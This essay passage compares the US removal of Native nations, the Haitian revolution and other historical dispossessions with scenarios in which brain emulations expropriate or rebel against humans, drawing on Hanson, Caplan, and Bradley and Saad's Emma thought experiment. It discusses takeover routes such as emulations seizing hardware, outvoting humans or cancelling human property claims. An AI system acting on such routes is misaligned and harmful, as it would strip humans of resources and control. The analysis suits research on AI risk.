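In 1830 Congress authorised the president to negotiate the removal of the Native nations still living east of the Mississippi. By the end of Andrew Jackson's presidency in 1837, his government had made almost 70 removal treaties, which moved nearly 50,000 people and opened 25 million acres to white settlement and slavery, according to the National Archives' *President Andrew Jackson's Message to Congress 'On Indian Removal' (1830)*. About 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokees died on the forced journey west in 1838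 and 1839. By 1850 the government had used 245 treaties to acquire more than 450 million acres for about $90 million, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Indian Removal*. It paid about 20 cents an acre, when its minimum price for settlers was $1.25.

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares each tribe's earliest recorded territory in what is now the contiguous United States with its land today. The combined area has shrunk by 98.9 per cent, counting overlapping territories separately for each tribe. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 per cent have no officially recognised land. The Native American population also fell, from perhaps 600,000 in 1800 to about 240,000 in 1900, while the country's total population grew from 5 million to 76 million.

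The break did not cause all the losses in these figures. Farrell and colleagues cover the whole period since Europeans arrived, and colonists had taken much of the Atlantic coast under British rule. Settlers who stayed in the empire also took land. Canada kept the proclamation, which became a basis for later treaties and appears in the country's constitution. But reserves cover well under 1 per cent of Canadian land. In Australia, Britain treated the land as if nobody owned it and made no treaties recognising Aboriginal ownership.

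Independence still removed a restraint on settlers, though a weak one, and peaceful self-government could do the same. When Britain gave Western Australia self-government in 1890, it required the colony to spend £5,000 a year on Aboriginal welfare, or 1 per cent of its revenue once that was larger. A board answering to the governor controlled the money. Settlers resented the rule, and their parliament got it repealed within eight years. Humans who peacefully handed power to emulations in return for a guaranteed 1 per cent of the economy would be relying on a similar promise.

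### Why settlers wanted the land without its people

In his influential paper *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argues that settlers come to stay, so they mainly need land from the people already there. Those people are an obstacle because they live on it. Settlers can remove them by killing them, moving them, or absorbing them until nobody is left with a separate claim. Wolfe calls invasion "a structure not an event", because the pressure continues as long as settlers want more land.

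Wolfe contrasts the treatment of Native Americans with slavery. American slaveholders wanted more workers, so the law made every child of an enslaved woman a slave. With Native Americans, the incentive was to reduce the number who could claim land, so officials often treated people of mixed ancestry as no longer Indian. Lorenzo Veracini's *Introducing Settler Colonial Studies* (2011) similarly distinguishes colonisers who tell the local people to work for them from settlers who tell them to go away.

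This theory can make the outcome seem more automatic than it was. For much of the eighteenth century, Britain and France both needed Native Americans as allies and fur suppliers, so they offered them gifts and made promises about land. After 1815, no European power was competing for the Ohio Valley, and the nations there had much less bargaining power. Settlers had wanted the land all along, but their desire for it became far more dangerous to the people living there once no powerful state needed those people.

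In his 1830 message to Congress, Jackson defended removal partly by comparing numbers, asking what good man would prefer forests with "a few thousand savages" to a prosperous republic of 12 million happy people. He also called removal generous because it might save the tribes from extinction. An emulation could use the same reasoning without hating humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. Someone who accepted this, and cared only about total well-being, might conclude that a human's share of energy should go to a thousand happy emulations instead.

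### Could humans be the people already there?

Emulations would need energy, metals and places to put hardware, though not farms. They would not arrive from another continent, so they would have to get these on a planet that humans already occupy and own. Humans would therefore be both the society that founded the colony and the people living on the land the colonists wanted.

In the fast case, the competition could start within months. Suppose emulations began by using 1 per cent of the world's electricity, and their use doubled every month with the economy. After seven months they would use more electricity than the world generates today. After 23 months they would use more power than the Earth receives from the sun. More efficient hardware could delay this, but not for long at that rate of growth. Nearly all the power computers use becomes heat, so even if emulations stayed inside their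 cities, as Hanson expects, they could make the rest of the planet too hot for crops.

In the slow case, the efficiency argument favours humans. One emulation would use as much electricity as 33,000 average people. But running emulations on every AI chip in the world would use less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity, and much of that hardware would be drawing power anyway. Humans might resent the cost of the electricity, but emulations that need so much of it could hardly crowd them out.

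Kinship might protect humans, since emulations would remember human parents and might want to keep humanity going even at some cost. Native Americans had no such protection, because the settlers did not see them as relatives. But kinship did not protect the Loyalists either. They spoke the patriots' language and had often been their neighbours, yet the new states confiscated many of their estates, and some 60,000 of them left. The Americans' relatives in Britain were safer, because the rebels did not want anything there.

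Humans would have one advantage over Native Americans. London had little reason to enforce its proclamation because it was protecting people it did not represent against its own subjects. A human government that limited emulations' energy use would be protecting its own voters, so it would have a much better reason to enforce the limit, but this would help only as long as it still had the power to do so. Humans might also give that power away without any revolt. Voters who came to see emulations as people could gradually give them the vote and the right to own companies, through decisions that each seemed reasonable, and later find themselves a small minority with little influence over energy policy.

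### What if emulations were property?

Emulations could be more like enslaved workers than settlers. Most settlers chose to go, could own land, and governed themselves once they arrived, but someone could own an emulation, decide when it ran, and prevent it from leaving. A revolt by enslaved people can harm their owners much more than the American Revolution harmed Britain.

Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine such a case in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In 2080 a company builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. To make sure she will not turn against humans, the company lets her think she has escaped and offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. This goes on for about ten million subjective years,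 which pass in just under two calendar years. The company then tests copies of her for roughly another ten billion subjective years before it sells her without restrictions, with special editions for armies and dictatorships.

Bradley and Saad do not present Emma as a prediction. They use her to identify ten wrongs that a company could easily commit while trying to make such a mind safe:

- creating her for profit, with harm foreseeable
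- destroying unwanted versions
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- making her work without pay or free consent
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

Several of these are also parts of Shulman's plan for keeping emulations loyal. A company could try to avoid the charge by making Emma want to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that it would have to shape her wishes before she could consent to that, and that consent obtained through years of deception would not be informed. The company could also argue that a less careful rival would treat emulations worse. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses to justify its actions.

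Their argument is about what humans would owe emulations, but it also matters for human safety, because the colonists went to war over much smaller injuries. Engineers could erase Emma's memories of the tests, but the company would presumably keep records, and a later copy might read them. Stopping the tests would be dangerous too, since some emulations might be hostile. One partial answer is to give emulations the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they have something to lose from a revolt.

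### Saint-Domingue

The most successful slave revolt in modern history took place in the French Caribbean colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In 1789 nearly half a million enslaved people lived there, along with about 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. Most of the enslaved adults had been born in Africa, and many worked on sugar plantations, where death rates were very high. In August 1791 thousands of enslaved people in the north rose up together, burned plantations and killed many of the owners.

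The revolt became a break from France only after Napoleon sent an army to take back control in 1802. French officials in the colony had freed the enslaved people in 1793, partly to gain soldiers against Britain and Spain, and the government in Paris confirmed this in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became a general, then fought for France. His constitution of 1801 made him governor for life but kept Saint-Domingue in the French empire. News that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe helped turn the population against Napoleon's army, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. Later that year its ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, and several thousand died.

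Freedom won the rebels' loyalty to France, and the threat of a return to slavery led them to break away. This fits the first of the three conditions from the comparison of colonies, that the homeland was taking away something the people already regarded as theirs. The break also harmed different people than the American one did. France lost its richest colony and most of an army, but the rebels never endangered French people at home. The colony's whites were in great danger. Humans would live on the same planet as the emulations they owned, so their position would be closer to that of the colony's whites.

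Slavery does not usually end in massacre, though. Most slave revolts failed, and when Britain and the United States freed millions of people, they did not take mass revenge on their former owners. Owners could also pause or delete rebel emulations, so a revolt would probably fail unless the emulations seized the hardware first.

### Would emulations be slaves?

Hanson doubts that most emulations would be slaves. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his Overcoming Bias reply to Bryan Caplan's review, he points out that most people in history were not slaves, even under strong competition. He argues that pain can drive people to do simple physical work but is a poor way to get creativity or initiative. Employers would copy the few hundred most productive people in the world, and nobody motivates such people today with threats.

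Caplan answered at Econlib that this evidence comes from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. Slaveholders who set high quotas usually waste workers by punishing people who are doing their best, because they cannot tell how much each person can do. An owner of many copies of one person would know that person's limits far more accurately, so threats would work better. Caplan also expects human law to treat emulations as things at first, which would let their creators enslave them.

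In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that early scanning would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either have expected decent treatment or have been killed against their will. But a volunteer can be wrong about what will happen to later copies. Hanson's 1994 essay also suggests that many early uploads might come from people frozen after death, who could not negotiate anything.

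The law seems to matter more here than how productive slaves are. Sugar planters did not need creative workers, and slavery lasted on their islands until governments or revolts ended it. In the slow case, emulations would be so expensive that an owner would have good reason both to treat one well and to stop it from leaving.

### Hanson's retirees

Hanson often uses gentler comparisons, such as children who could refuse to support their elderly parents but rarely do. In *The Age of Em* he uses a similar one to defend his hope that humans, who would own everything at the start, could live like retirees. Workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone depends on, and partly because many retirees are their relatives and friends. Hanson admits that workers expect to retire one day, while emulations would not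 expect to become human. But he says emulations would also retire, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, which is about robots of all kinds, Hanson explains why he puts so much weight on law. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire to would look for people they liked, low prices and little crime, and would be unlikely to study a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson argues that humans should likewise want artificial minds to keep the peace with them under the same law that those minds use among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on the same blog, he adds that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that later generations could never develop values the older ones dislike.

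The Cherokees' experience casts doubt on this hope. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper in 1828. Their land rights rested on treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave their land away by lottery anyway. White farmers did not have to fear being next, because the state could take land from Cherokees without weakening anyone else's title. Caplan remarks at Econlib that nobody would call foragers and farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's wealth. But Native American nations lost their land even though they had once held most of the continent.

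But Cherokee land was easy to tell apart from white people's land, while humans' investments might be hard to separate from those of emulations. If humans and emulations owned shares in the same companies and kept their money in the same banks, cancelling the humans' claims could cause a panic that also ruined emulations. This supports Hanson's advice to mix the two groups' institutions. Mixing them would protect humans less if records showed which owners were biological, because a law could then apply only to those owners.

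### How a small risk adds up

Caplan's main objection to the retiree argument is that many generations of emulations would pass in one calendar year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he argues, the chance for the year would be around 40 per cent.

If the risk per generation is *p*, and each generation's risk is independent of the others, the chance that expropriation happens at least once in *n* generations is

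*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the cumulative chance takes about 102 generations to reach 40 per cent. At a speed-up of 1,000, a calendar year contains only 40 generations of 25 subjective years, so the chance over that year is 18 per cent.

| Speed-up | Length of a generation | Generations in one calendar year | Chance of expropriation that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,550 | 25 subjective years | 102 | 40% |
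| 1,000 | 9.8 subjective years | 102 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% |
| 5 | 25 subjective years | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Caplan says that emulations would experience "millennia" in a human year, so he may have had a higher speed in mind. An 18 per cent risk of losing everything within a year would still be alarming. But the 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Over 40 generations, a risk of 0.05 per cent per generation gives a total risk of 2 per cent, and a risk of 2 per cent per generation gives 55 per cent.

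Hanson replied that he could not offer as much reassurance as Caplan thought he was offering. He had called human retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the emulation era. Caplan answered that he wanted to know whether his argument was wrong and was not asking for guarantees. Hanson's later summary of their debate covers growth and slavery but not this question.

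Hanson could have pointed out that the calculation wrongly treats each generation's risk as independent. The same banks, courts and constitution would last through many generations, so the risks would be connected. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that these institutions are completely secure, and a 10 per cent chance that they are fragile, with a 5 per cent risk of expropriation in each generation. The risk for the first generation is again 0.5 per cent, but the total after 40 generations is about 9 per cent, and it can never exceed 10 per cent, however fast emulations run. In that case the danger would depend mainly on how well humans had designed the institutions at the start.

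Whether the risk is constant matters less than whether its average is closer to 0.05 or to 2 per cent. If it rose steadily from zero to 1 per cent over 40 generations, the total would still be about 18 per cent, the same as for a constant 0.5 per cent. The risk could fall as emulations got used to paying humans, or rise as they stopped needing human-owned power stations. Saved states might also slow the change between generations, since a worker restarted from one after a subjective century would still remember its human friends.

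Even very old property rights can end suddenly. English monasteries had lived on rents for centuries when Henry VIII and Parliament took their land between 1536 and 1540, even though the monasteries were under the same law as their neighbours and the monks had relatives in many local families. Most of the monks survived, and many received pensions. Caplan's calculation is also about expropriation, although in his rejoinder he describes the result as humans being wiped out. Unlike the monks, humans in Hanson's scenario could not find other work, so they would need the emulations that had taken their property to give some of it back.
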